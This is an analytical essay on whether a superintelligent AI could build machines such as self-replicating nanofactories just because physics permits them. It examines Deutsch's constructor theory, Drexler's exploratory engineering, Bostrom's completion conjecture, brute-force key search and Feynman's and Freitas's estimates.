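# Inferring an AI's physical capabilities from what the laws of physics permit

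## The question and the steps of the inference

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often predict that it will build machines that nobody today knows how to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes one such forecast, in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft, probably within a year or two. Some writers support such forecasts by arguing that the laws of physics do not forbid these machines, so an AI far more capable than any human would find a way to make them. This is an inference from what physics allows to what a particular agent could do, and people who have thought hard about it disagree on how far it holds.

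*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes microscopic factories that run on sunlight, draw their raw materials from the air and build copies of themselves, doubling in number every hour. The page is part of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The page's technical basis is *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines that would place atoms and molecules exactly where a designer wants them. No one has built such a factory, so the example raises the question of what would justify saying that an advanced AI could.

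### Four claims about one machine

People use the word "possible" for at least four claims about the factory, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that nobody has shown the factory to be impossible. The same can be said of a feat that no one has examined and of one that many experts have examined without finding a fault, so the claim's weight depends on who looked and how hard. Chris Phoenix relied heavily on this claim in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. He wrote that no scientist had yet demonstrated a substantial problem with molecular manufacturing, the proposed production of large objects by machines that place atoms or molecules exactly, and he challenged critics to give specifics. But he also granted that scientists need not accept a proposal merely because they cannot find the error in it. He wrote that they should say "I don't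 know" and wait for the engineering.

To refute this claim, a critic must show that it conflicts with a law of physics. Finding a fault in one design is not enough. The physicist David Deutsch illustrates the difference in *Constructor Theory* (2012) with a perpetual motion machine. An inventor who learns only that an axle exerts too little torque on a wheel may waste years designing better axles, but can stop after learning that the machine would violate a conservation law.

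A stronger claim is that the factory is physically permitted, meaning that it is consistent with the laws of physics, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. Deutsch makes this exact by defining a "task" as a transformation of matter, fully described by everything that goes in and comes out, including the energy source and the waste. The task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to perform it again. The factory's task is to turn air and sunlight into a second factory and some waste, while remaining able to do so again. Whether a task is possible in this sense does not depend on anyone's knowledge, tools or deadline.

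The most direct evidence that physics permits a feat is an existence proof, a working example from nature or human engineering. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that algae are micron-wide, solar-powered and self-copying, and Deutsch describes the life of a single-celled photosynthesising organism as a task that turns small molecules and light into a cell and waste. Such organisms prove that physics permits any feat described in those terms, but not that it permits a diamond factory that doubles every hour. The more detail a forecaster adds to the description, the fewer existing things can serve as proof. Epoch AI has a similar worry about arguments from fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Such cases show that physical things can double very fast, but nobody knows whether the analogy holds for an AI's machines, and the choice of comparison can be disputed endlessly.

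Where no example exists, calculation can take its place. Drexler uses the term "exploratory engineering" for analysing designs that nobody can yet build, using known physics. Its practitioners favour designs that they can analyse with confidence over designs that would perform best or that a laboratory could make soon (Nanowerk, 2013). In a passage that Phoenix quotes, Drexler rules out any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. A calculation made under these rules is good evidence, but it can be no better than its models and its list of things that might go wrong.

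Someone may also claim more than that physics permits the factory, namely that a method exists for getting from today's materials and tools to the finished factory through some sequence of operations. Deutsch remarks that the parts of a car do assemble themselves through random jostling, at a very low rate, but rust away much faster. Physics permits a car to appear that way, but no one would call it a method of making cars. He also notes that simple products can require elaborate equipment. The simplest apparatus that turns hydrogen atoms into one Higgs particle may well be an accelerator kilometres across.

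The finished product is the best evidence that a method exists, and a route on which someone has demonstrated every stage is the next best. Spaceflight once lacked both. According to Drexler in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers early in the twentieth century understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. But they lacked the metalworking and the engineering expertise to build large aerospace vehicles. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle warn readers in a similar position against confusing "mere glimpses of the summit" with being near it.

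The strongest claim is that a method is feasible, meaning that a given agent can find it and carry it out in a given time with the materials, energy and knowledge it has. A demonstration establishes this. Without one, somebody has to estimate how large the search is, how many experiments it takes and how quickly the necessary equipment can grow. The time limit matters a great deal. Two people can agree about everything else while one expects the solar factory in three years and the other in three thousand. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, asks those who doubt that radical technologies will arrive whether their scepticism concerns "ultimate feasibility or merely … timescales".

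These questions are separate in practice. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reported little consensus on atomically precise manufacturing, another name for what Drexler proposed, including whether it is feasible, how to develop it, and when, if ever, anyone might do so.

### From "permitted" to "the AI could do it"

An agent that builds the factory has shown, in the same stroke, that a method exists and that physics permits the result. The inference at issue goes the other way, from the weaker claim to the stronger, and so it needs extra premises:

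1. The feat is physically permitted.
2. If physics permits a feat, some method leads to it from the materials and tools that exist now.
3. A superintelligence would find such a method.
4. It could also carry the method out in the time available, with the materials, energy and equipment at its disposal.
5. Therefore a superintelligence could accomplish the feat in that time.

Anyone who starts from "nobody has shown it to be impossible" still has to argue for step 1. Steps 1 and 2 concern the world in which the AI would have to work, so their truth does not depend on how clever it is. Deutsch conjectures that any properly connected network of possible tasks is itself a possible task. If he is right, physics permits a route when it permits every stage and the stages are properly connected. This helps an engineer who already has the stages, but it does not supply them.

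Steps 3 and 4 do depend on the agent, and even confident forecasters rely on more than physics to support them. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that Drexler's machines could be achievable in principle but still beyond the first smarter-than-human AIs. It guesses that a superintelligence could build them, but this relies on two further judgements, that the work is mostly a challenge that thinking can solve and that testing need not take very long. Someone could accept all of Drexler's calculations and still reject either judgement.

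### A method that exists but cannot be found

Cryptography provides a clear example in which step 2 holds and step 3 fails. The most widely used form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common method of scrambling data, has a key of 128 binary digits, which can be written as 32 letters and numerals. Physics permits typing the right 32 characters, so a method of unlocking the data exists. A child could carry it out in less than a minute, but only by knowing which characters to type.

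There are 2^128 keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about ten trillion years, to try them all. On average it would find the key in half that time, which is still hundreds of times the age of the universe (about 14 billion years). Even with all the computing power that now goes into mining bitcoin, the search would take about 9 billion years, according to Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026). Coding Horror's *Brute Force Key Attacks Are for Dummies* repeats an example it credits to Burt Kaliski, in which computers the size of a grain of sand cover the whole Earth to a depth of one metre, and each tests a key in the time light takes to cross one grain. They would need 1,000 years on average. Physics may well permit that layer of computers, but nobody has it, so this version of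 the attack fails at step 4.

Quantum computers do not make the attack feasible either. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search procedure, reduces the number of trials to about its square root, here around 2^64. But Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that the trials must run one after another, and that dividing the search among many machines loses much of the speedup. With 65,536 machines, each one's share of the work shrinks by a factor of only 256. On assumptions that favour the attacker, he calculates that breaking one key within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel.

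The same procedure has worked on shorter keys. In July 1998, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours, at 92 billion keys a second. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits, which multiplies the work by about 4.7 × 10^21. No law of physics distinguishes the two cases, so one has to calculate the size of each search to tell them apart.

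All of these figures apply to trying keys, and a calculation about one method doesn't limit what an agent can do by another. An attacker might find a flaw in the cipher. The US standards body NIST, which Valsorda quotes, expects AES-128 to remain secure for decades on the assumption that nobody finds one, but no one has proved that none exists. An attacker who wants the message rather than the key could also bribe someone who has the message.

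The key is also an extreme case because only one key works and the attacker learns nothing from a near miss. A guess with one wrong digit fails in the same way as a guess with sixty. Changing either feature would make the key easy to find. If the lock confirmed each correct digit in turn, 128 trials would be enough. If one key in every million worked, the attacker would need about a million guesses, which a computer can make in moments.

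Most engineering is more like the altered locks. If a wing lifts too little, its builder can still measure how much it lifts and test the engine separately. Many different designs may also do the job. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that inventors produced many unworkable aircraft in the seventeenth century and earlier, yet flight was possible, and only one attempt had to succeed. Similarly, a solar-powered machine that copies itself need not be microscopic. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on AI and physical production, argues that ordinary robot factories could replicate themselves with current physical technology once AI does all the cognitive work. So the secret key shows that step 3 can fail, but it is a poor guide to how often. The partial feedback that makes engineering tractable comes largely from experiments, though, and how many of those a superintelligence would need is a separate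 dispute.

### Bounds and estimates

Forecasters also argue about quantities, such as how fast the factory could copy itself. A lower bound is a level the true limit cannot be below, and an upper bound is a level it cannot exceed. A best estimate is the value someone expects after weighing all the evidence, and it may prove too high or too low.

Algae double in less than a day, so physics permits copying at least that fast. Energy supply sets an upper bound. A square metre of ground in full sun receives roughly 1,000 watts, so a factory powered only by sunlight cannot do chemical work faster than that per square metre, however good its design. These bounds don't determine how fast the first self-copying factory would copy itself if an AI built one, so that rate has to be estimated.

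The If Anyone Builds It page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* derives a lower bound on how fast existing hardware could run human-style thought. The fastest biological neurons fire about 100 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. If doing the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, which the page considers a very generous allowance, existing hardware could support human-style thought at 10,000 times human speed. Because the allowance is so large, the figure can serve as a lower bound, but it is a poor prediction of any actual AI's speed. The bound depends on the allowance being large enough, and the page acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "choosing" whether to fire.

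Drexler described his aim, in words that Phoenix quotes, as finding "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". Those bounds belong to step 1 because they concern what physics permits. A reader who treats them as lower bounds on what a particular AI could build has assumed steps 2, 3 and 4 without noticing.

### Four positions

Writers fall into roughly four camps. Some, like Deutsch, regard physical law as the only lasting limit. According to Barnum's (2012) review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch holds that problems are solvable and that people who fail to solve one have not acquired the knowledge they need. Others, among them Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that living things and Drexler's cautious calculations already set a high lower bound on what physics permits, and that a superintelligence would probably reach it. Sceptics answer that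 possibility is little evidence of capability, since proving step 1 does not help establish the next three steps. Epoch AI wants a separate estimate for each technology, in which the forecaster defines the machine, states what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and works out how long development would take.

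## The view that physical law is the only lasting limit

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that only the laws of nature can make a feat permanently impossible. The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes the central passage, which sorts all imaginable changes to physical objects into three kinds. Some, such as sending a message faster than light, never happen because the laws of nature forbid them. Others, such as the formation of stars out of hydrogen, happen by themselves. The rest happen only where the necessary knowledge exists, either in genes, as when air and water become a tree, or in brains, as when people turn raw materials into a radio telescope. Deutsch concludes that there is a "momentous dichotomy", in which any transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources" is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable given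 the right knowledge".

Whether physics permits a feat may depend on the time and resources available. Deutsch gives the example of turning hydrogen into a greater mass of gold. Under relativity, the energy added must be at least the extra mass times the square of the speed of light. Making two kilograms of gold from one kilogram of hydrogen therefore takes at least 9 × 10^16 joules, or about 25 terawatt-hours. Deutsch presumes that no machine could come close to this minimum, so the real boundary between possible and impossible lies somewhere above it. There is certainly a boundary, but its exact position is unknown, and Deutsch draws it only schematically.

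### The argument from regularities

Deutsch argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that no law forbids some transformation, but that technology could never achieve it, whatever anyone came to know.
2. The fact that nobody could ever achieve it would be a testable regularity in nature.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
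5. So the laws would forbid the transformation after all, which contradicts the supposition.

In step 2, Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in counting a claim as testable if some observation could refute it. The claim that a thing can never be done is testable in this sense because one success would refute it, even though nobody can try out every possible piece of knowledge.

A more serious problem is that some things fail to happen only by accident. Perhaps nobody will ever make a solid gold ball a mile across, but it would be strange to conclude that a law forbids one. Deutsch grants in his 2012 paper that a permitted task may never be performed, either by accident or because of a "parochial" obstacle, meaning that we lack the knowledge or the wealth. Only an obstacle that no knowledge could ever overcome would count against his view, and he argues that a true statement of such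 an obstacle would express a law of nature.

This argument largely begs the question. If a law of nature is simply whatever makes an obstacle impossible to overcome in this way, then nothing could fall between the two halves of the dichotomy, and the argument gives a doubter no new reason to accept it. Deutsch presents the reasoning as his "motivation" for applying the word "possible" to everything that the laws do not forbid, which is closer to defending a definition than to discovering a fact about technology.

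The argument also depends on a disputed view of what laws are. Preposterous Universe's *Ned Hall on Possible Worlds and the Laws of Nature* describes the dispute between "Humeans" (named after the philosopher David Hume), who think that laws are convenient summaries of what actually happens, and "anti-Humeans", who think that laws exist in their own right and bring about what happens next. A Humean could accept that nobody ever performs a certain feat without counting that fact as a law, because it is too minor or too complicated to include in the summary. Deutsch needs laws to be more than summaries, and he acknowledges that his approach is incompatible with the Humean view.

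A critic might also propose mathematics as a limit that is neither physical law nor ignorance. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Deutsch replies that computers are physical objects, and that different laws of physics would in general make different functions computable. He therefore counts limits on computation as consequences of physical law. This preserves the division between physical law and ignorance, but it means that physical law forbids anything the laws rule out through any chain of reasoning, however long. Checking a design against the conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics covers only a small part of what is forbidden.

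### Constructors and possible tasks

With constructor theory, Deutsch tries to make the dichotomy part of fundamental physics. Physicists usually predict what will happen from an initial state and laws of motion. In *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), Deutsch and Chiara Marletto propose instead that all other laws of physics can be expressed as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why.

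A "constructor" is anything that can cause a transformation without any net change in its ability to cause it again. A catalyst is a constructor because it speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged. A factory is only approximately a constructor, because its robots make mistakes and wear out. A machine that stops when its internal battery runs down does not qualify, but the same machine without the battery might, if charged batteries count as inputs to the transformation.

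*Constructor theory of time* (2025) calls a task possible if there is no finite bound on how accurately or reliably something could perform it. A task can be consistent with the laws of motion and still fail this condition, a distinction central to *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016). When a dropped ball comes to rest, its energy warms the floor slightly. The known laws of motion are reversible, so they also permit a freak event in which a warm floor cools and throws the ball back up. But a machine that reliably turned heat entirely into work, with no other effect, would violate the second law of thermodynamics, so that task is impossible even though turning work into heat is possible.

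Deutsch also counts a task as possible only if some chain of steps leads to it from things found in nature. He imagines a machine that could keep working if one already existed, but that nobody could build from naturally occurring resources, and he classes its task as impossible. When a task includes building the machine and obtaining its materials, he calls it "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made slaves find their own materials for bricks.

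That would supply much of the premise that a method exists for any permitted feat. It also makes it harder to show that a feat is possible. To call the solar-powered factory possible in Deutsch's sense, one has to show both that a finished factory would run and that some chain of steps could produce the first one. What occurs naturally depends partly on local conditions, so a chain of steps that works in one place may not work in another.

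Constructor theory is still a proposal, and Deutsch says that its principles may be false. He also does not claim that it has settled which disputed machines are possible. His examples of unsettled disputes include controlled fusion, immortality and "molecular assemblers", the machines on which Drexler's proposals rely. He says that such disputes have been based more on the participants' intuitions than on science. He also says that existing physics can show that a task is impossible, but cannot show that one is possible until someone has designed a constructor for it.

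Deutsch's fallibilism, the view that our best theories may well be false, adds to the uncertainty. Barnum thinks it undermines some of Deutsch's claims, mainly about quantum theory. It also affects how anyone can use the dichotomy, because the true laws determine whether a feat is forbidden, but an engineer can consult only the best current theories. A feat that current theory permits may turn out to be forbidden, or the reverse.

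### What "given the right knowledge" leaves out

*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a largely sympathetic essay, raises the worry that Deutsch's position is empty because it may only amount to the claim that anyone who has a solution has a solution. The essay answers that Deutsch is claiming that the laws of physics are the only barriers to knowledge. It also stresses that he guarantees only that someone could solve a given problem, not that anyone will.

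This claim about barriers needs its own defence, because the dichotomy assumes that the knowledge can be obtained. According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, Deutsch compares unknowable things to Zeus, since they would affect our lives while remaining beyond explanation. The essay adds that if anything were unknowable, everything it affected would be unknowable too, so people who could never grasp relativity could not understand how planets orbit or apples fall. This goes too far, because Newton knew nothing of relativity, yet engineers used his mechanics to build bridges and steam engines. Knowledge with a permanent gap could still be very useful, so the usefulness of what we know does not show that there are no gaps.

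The science journalist John Horgan attacks the same claim in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*. He sides with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Horgan adds that science is already running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. His main example is quantum mechanics, which he says most physicists cannot really understand. But he also credits it with lasers and semiconductors, so people evidently built these without the kind of understanding he means. An AI might not share the limits of human brains. The economic limits are harder to dismiss, since any builder has a finite budget.

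In a later interview, which Horgan published as *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch called the arguments against his optimism "as untenable as ever". He repeated, without giving a new argument, that only the laws of physics put insurmountable obstacles in the way of creating knowledge.

Even if Deutsch is right about barriers, knowledge can take a very long time to find. The "given time" in the dichotomy is the time a transformation takes once someone knows how to bring it about. For example, typing in a secret key takes less than a minute, but only for someone who already has the key.

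However one describes the task, the phrase "given the right knowledge" leaves out what it would take to learn whatever the builder does not yet know. This is true even if the task includes the search for a design. Suppose the task starts in a world where nobody knows how to build the solar-powered factory and ends ten years later with a finished factory. This longer task is also either forbidden or achievable given the right knowledge, but the right knowledge is now knowledge of how to find the design within ten years, and perhaps nobody has that either.

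What one AI could do in one decade depends mostly on what it would take to overcome a lack of knowledge and wealth. Deutsch sets these obstacles aside as parochial, which is right when he is asking what could ever happen, but they are the ones that would stop a particular builder with a deadline. He defines an entity's wealth as the set of transformations it could perform without creating new knowledge. An AI would start the decade with whatever wealth it could command, and a forecaster would have to estimate how quickly it could gain more.

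Deutsch describes a future in which wealth consists almost entirely of knowledge. It would begin once there are "universal constructors", programmable machines that can perform every task that any programmable constructor could. An AI would still have to build the first one with existing equipment. It might also have to wait for results, since Deutsch expects that a universal constructor would typically start a job by building a more specialised constructor, which may have to build another. He doesn't know how small a universal constructor could be. He writes that if the smallest is much larger than molecular scale, general-purpose nanotechnology will never be independent of large-scale control and support systems.

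The dichotomy also gives little help to forecasts about superintelligence because Deutsch's argument contains no premise about speed. Deutsch regards people as "universal explainers". According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, only memory and processing speed limit what such a being can explain, and it can always add more of both. If that is right, humanity could eventually reach anything a superintelligence could, and the superintelligence's advantage would be getting there faster.

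Deutsch avoids giving dates on principle. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he distinguishes prediction, which is reasoned from present knowledge, from prophecy, which comes from an inability to imagine future knowledge. A date for a machine that depends on undiscovered ideas looks much more like prophecy.

### Bostrom's prediction about the long run

The philosopher Nick Bostrom does make a prediction, though without a date, in a longer essay also called *The Future of Humanity*. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease. By a possible technology he means one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

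Deutsch's claim includes no such forecast. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) restates constructor theory and notes that a possible task is not guaranteed to occur. Bostrom expects the capabilities to arrive because research can reach them by many routes. Even if nobody funds a field, better instruments and understanding from elsewhere may help it until a tiny effort is enough to develop the neglected technology. The order of discoveries would then affect when people obtain a capability but not whether they do, though they may never use it.

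Bostrom insists that the conjecture is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. A technology might be so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. He leaves open whether difficulty alone could put a physically permitted technology permanently out of reach, a question Deutsch tries to settle by argument.

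Bostrom's conjecture covers only important basic technological capabilities, so it could still be true if a machine that nobody needs were never built. EA Forum's summary, *Technological completion conjecture*, extends it to every technological capability that physics allows.

The condition that research continues may not be met. In his shorter chapter, Bostrom recalls arguing that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster this century below 25 percent. He means a disaster that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Many such disasters would end research before it was complete.

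A prediction of this kind can be reasonable even when nobody can say what will happen soon. Bostrom compares it to a journey in which it may be very hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. The comparison depends on knowing how long the journey is, and nobody knows how long the solar-powered factory would take to develop or whether physics permits it in the form described.

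Deutsch's view is still a good answer to the claim that people will never build something merely because nobody can see how to build it today. That ignorance need not last. If physics permits a feat and a route to it exists, some agent that learned enough could eventually accomplish it, though the view doesn't specify which agent or when.

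## The view that physics and biology give a lower bound

Drexler claims less than Deutsch about what technology could achieve, but he is far more specific. Deutsch holds that people with the right knowledge could do anything the laws of nature don't forbid. Drexler admits that his atom-placing machines "will not be able to build everything that could exist", a line from his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) that Freitas quotes in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. He describes particular machines and calculates how well they would perform. If the calculations are right, the best machines physics permits are at least as good as the ones he describes. Yudkowsky and Soares add living cells as a second source of evidence.

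### Exploratory engineering

Most engineers find their mistakes by building a product and testing it. Exploratory engineers design machines that nobody can build yet, so their method consists largely of ways to make up for the lack of tests. The computer scientist Nick Szabo writes in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), which takes its title from Drexler's other name for the method, that the aim is to show that a technology can happen, without predicting that it will.

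As a precaution, the designer uses only old, well-tested physics. Szabo excludes wormholes, because the theory behind them is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts, because they would need new science as well as new machines. The preference for designs that are easy to analyse also narrows the choice of materials. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle concentrate on parts made of stiff, diamond-like hydrocarbons, and say that a machine able to build with most of the chemical elements would be much harder to analyse. The designer also leaves wide safety margins, so that the machine would still work if one number were moderately wrong.

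These rules require much more than a lack of proof that the machine is impossible. In the appendix on method in *Nanosystems*, which Phoenix quotes, Drexler rejects any proposal that is "inadequately substantiated", even if no known law forbids it, which puts the burden of proof on the designer.

With these precautions, the designer claims only a lower bound on what physics permits. *Physical Limits of Computing* explains that a theorist can derive firm upper bounds on computers from abstract physical principles, without considering any particular technology. A lower bound, however, needs at least one specific design, and everything that design relies on has to work.

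For this reason Drexler spends much of *Nanosystems* on what could go wrong. Before he describes any large machine, he works out how far heat would shake parts out of position, how often a tool would misplace an atom, how radiation would damage the structure, and how much energy moving parts would waste. He then turns to gears, motors, computers and factories. In a late chapter he reasons backwards from the finished factory, through simpler machines that work in liquid, to tools that chemists might make first. He was therefore looking for a way to build the machines as well as asking whether they were physically possible, though his precise calculations mostly concern the finished machines.

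He has continued to describe the method modestly. The abstract of his 2013 Oxford Martin School lecture, *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology*, promises answers to "a limited yet illuminating range of questions", but also technologies that could transform the material basis of civilisation. Drexler sees no conflict between the two, because he thinks even cautious designs would far outperform existing machines.

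### Computers made of sliding rods

The computers in *Nanosystems* are a good example. They use rods instead of electric currents, and each rod can slide a short distance along a channel. A rod's position represents a 0 or a 1. A knob on one rod either blocks a second rod that crosses it or lets it pass, depending on the first rod's position. This makes a logic gate, and enough gates can be combined into a computer.

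Yudkowsky and Soares explain in If Anyone Builds It that Drexler chose rods because they were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics. Predicting how an electronic device a few atoms wide will behave requires working out the quantum mechanics of its electrons, whereas a rod's behaviour depends mostly on its mass, its stiffness and how hard heat shakes it.

The choice makes the computer slow. Freitas explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that a mechanical signal travels through diamond at about the speed of sound, 10^4 metres per second, while an electronic signal may travel at close to the speed of light. He estimates that rods could not switch faster than about once every 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and that electronic devices might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. A company that could make the electronic kind would be foolish to sell this computer instead. But if the rods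 would work, the best molecular computer that physics permits is at least as good as this one.

Later designs suggest that Drexler left room for improvement. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he and Merkle analysed a different type of computer four years later and calculated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. *Nanosystems* contains a rough sketch of a robotic arm made of millions of atoms, and a later designer needed only 2,596 atoms for a similar machine. But these are still calculations, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the new heat estimate came from a less cautious analysis.

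Even conservative designs can greatly outperform existing products. In the conference abstract *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, Drexler estimates that chips of the time used about 10^11 atoms per device, against about 100 in a conservative molecular design. He also expects aerospace structures to weigh a fiftieth as much as existing ones of the same size and strength, given the known properties of diamond and graphite. This second estimate shows how easily a lower bound can leave out relevant physical requirements. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that diamond is more fragile than iron, because its regular bonds make it break all at once. A spacecraft has to survive cracks and impacts as well as steady loads, so diamond's strength alone does not establish how light a spacecraft could be.

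### How secure the calculated bound is

All of these figures assume a factory that can place atoms exactly. If nobody can build one, calculating how well its products would work sets no bound on what anyone can have. Drexler (1991) had already treated manufacturing and computing together in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and *Nanosystems* also analyses the factory in its own right.

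Outside reviewers have been less sure of the results than a lower bound requires. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's analysis, looking at error rates, speed and energy efficiency, among other things. It concluded that these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. In the letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler welcomes the review as vindication after years in which officials had dismissed the subject, and it did count against those who called his machines impossible. But a lower bound is a prediction that performance will not fall below a certain level, so the committee's conclusion means that the bound is uncertain too.

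Jacob Rintamaki, who wants to see the technology developed, reached a similar verdict in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). He thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would not be as fast or strong as Drexler suggests. He also says that researchers have published only a handful of relevant experiments. If he is right about speed and strength, some of Drexler's numbers are too high to be lower bounds.

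The bound is also for a different machine than the solar-powered factory. *Nanosystems* claims in its opening list, which Rintamaki quotes, that production systems could double their own stock of equipment in less than 10^4 seconds, about 2.8 hours. Drexler explains in his 2006 letter that the book describes desktop-sized factories. Further study had persuaded him that the tiny self-copying machines he imagined in 1986 would be needlessly complex and inefficient. His later paper, *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), again discusses "factory-style systems". A microscopic factory running on air and sunlight would have to collect its own chemicals, while a desktop factory would receive them already prepared.

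The energy available from sunlight does not rule out such a machine. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram of carbon, the energy that burning the carbon would release. A layer of diamond one micron thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre, so making it takes about 115,000 joules per square metre. Full sunlight delivers that much in about two minutes, so a layer of micron-thick factories could double in an hour at an efficiency of about 3 percent. Each square metre of new factories would need the carbon from about 17 cubic metres of air, and once the factories covered the ground, further layers would be in the shade. A lower bound would also require a design for every part of the factory, including the parts that gather carbon and copy the rest.

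### Feynman's estimate of storage

The physicist Richard Feynman made a simpler calculation of this sort in a 1959 lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", to find how small a copy of all the world's books could be. He estimated that the books contained about 10^15 bits, allowed 100 atoms for each bit, and concluded that the copy would fit into a cube 1/200 of an inch (0.127 millimetres) wide. The arithmetic is sound, because 10^17 atoms would fill such a cube with about 460,000 along each edge. They would be 0.27 nanometres apart, which is an ordinary distance between neighbouring atoms in a solid.

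This was a safe lower bound because, as Feynman pointed out, DNA already uses only about 50 atoms per bit, half of what he had allowed. DNA proves that matter can hold information this densely, but not that anyone could write and read a metal cube of this density quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the cube with a modern 2-terabyte memory card and suggest that Feynman came within three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) of what engineers would later achieve. Their own figures give a factor of about 6,000. They say that the card's storage element is 0.6 millimetres on each side and holds 17.6 trillion bits, or 1/57 of Feynman's total. The element is 4.7 times as wide as Feynman's cube, so it has about 105 times the volume and about 1/6,000 of the storage density.

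The true gap is probably larger. Memory chips in such cards are several millimetres wide, so 0.6 millimetres looks more like the thickness of a stack of chips than its width. A whole microSD card measures about 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres. If all of that volume is counted as storage, the card is about 4.6 million times less dense than the cube, and the right figure lies between 6,000 and 4.6 million.

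This does not count against Feynman's bound, which concerned what physics permits. But anyone who had used the bound to forecast commercial memory would still have been badly wrong after more than sixty years of rapid miniaturisation. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed. They still regard Feynman's approach as an unusually good guide to the decades that followed. Feynman did foresee the direction of progress, but the density he calculated was a poor guide to how far it would get.

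His lecture also shows that physical limits are a poor guide to when something will be achieved. According to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Feynman offered $1,000 for a working electric motor no more than 1/64 of an inch across, and another $1,000 for shrinking a page of text to 1/25,000 of its size. Physics permitted both all along, but he paid the first prize in 1960 and the second in 1985.

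### Freitas's artificial red blood cell

Freitas applied the same approach to a complete machine. In an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he recalls spending 1995 and 1996 on a detailed design for a "relatively simple" medical device, an artificial red blood cell that he calls a respirocyte. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2000) describes it as a sphere one micron across, made of 18 billion precisely arranged atoms, which stores gas at 1,000 atmospheres and runs on glucose from the blood. Respirocytes would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a person with enough of them could hold their breath for roughly four hours.

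Most of the gain comes from the pressure. A natural red cell has a volume of about 90 cubic microns and contains about 280 million molecules of haemoglobin, each of which can hold four oxygen molecules. That is about 12 million oxygen molecules per cubic micron. At 1,000 atmospheres and body temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 24 billion molecules per cubic micron, nearly 2,000 times as many. Freitas's figure of 236 times is far lower, partly because the sphere also has to hold carbon dioxide and a good deal of machinery.

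The wall has to withstand the pressure. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Freitas calculated that a micron-sized vessel of flawless diamond or corundum would conservatively tolerate 100,000 atmospheres, and he filled it to 1,000 to leave a hundredfold margin. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, gives the formula for the pressure at which a hollow sphere bursts:

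p = 2st/r

Here s is the strength of the material, t is the thickness of the wall and r is the radius of the sphere. If flawless diamond has a strength of 50 billion pascals, a sphere with a radius of half a micron needs a wall about 50 nanometres thick to hold 100,000 atmospheres. That wall would contain about 25 billion atoms, more than the whole respirocyte has, so a single outer shell of this strength could not provide the full hundredfold margin. But a 10-nanometre wall would need only about 5 billion atoms and would hold nearly 20,000 atmospheres, about 20 times the working pressure.

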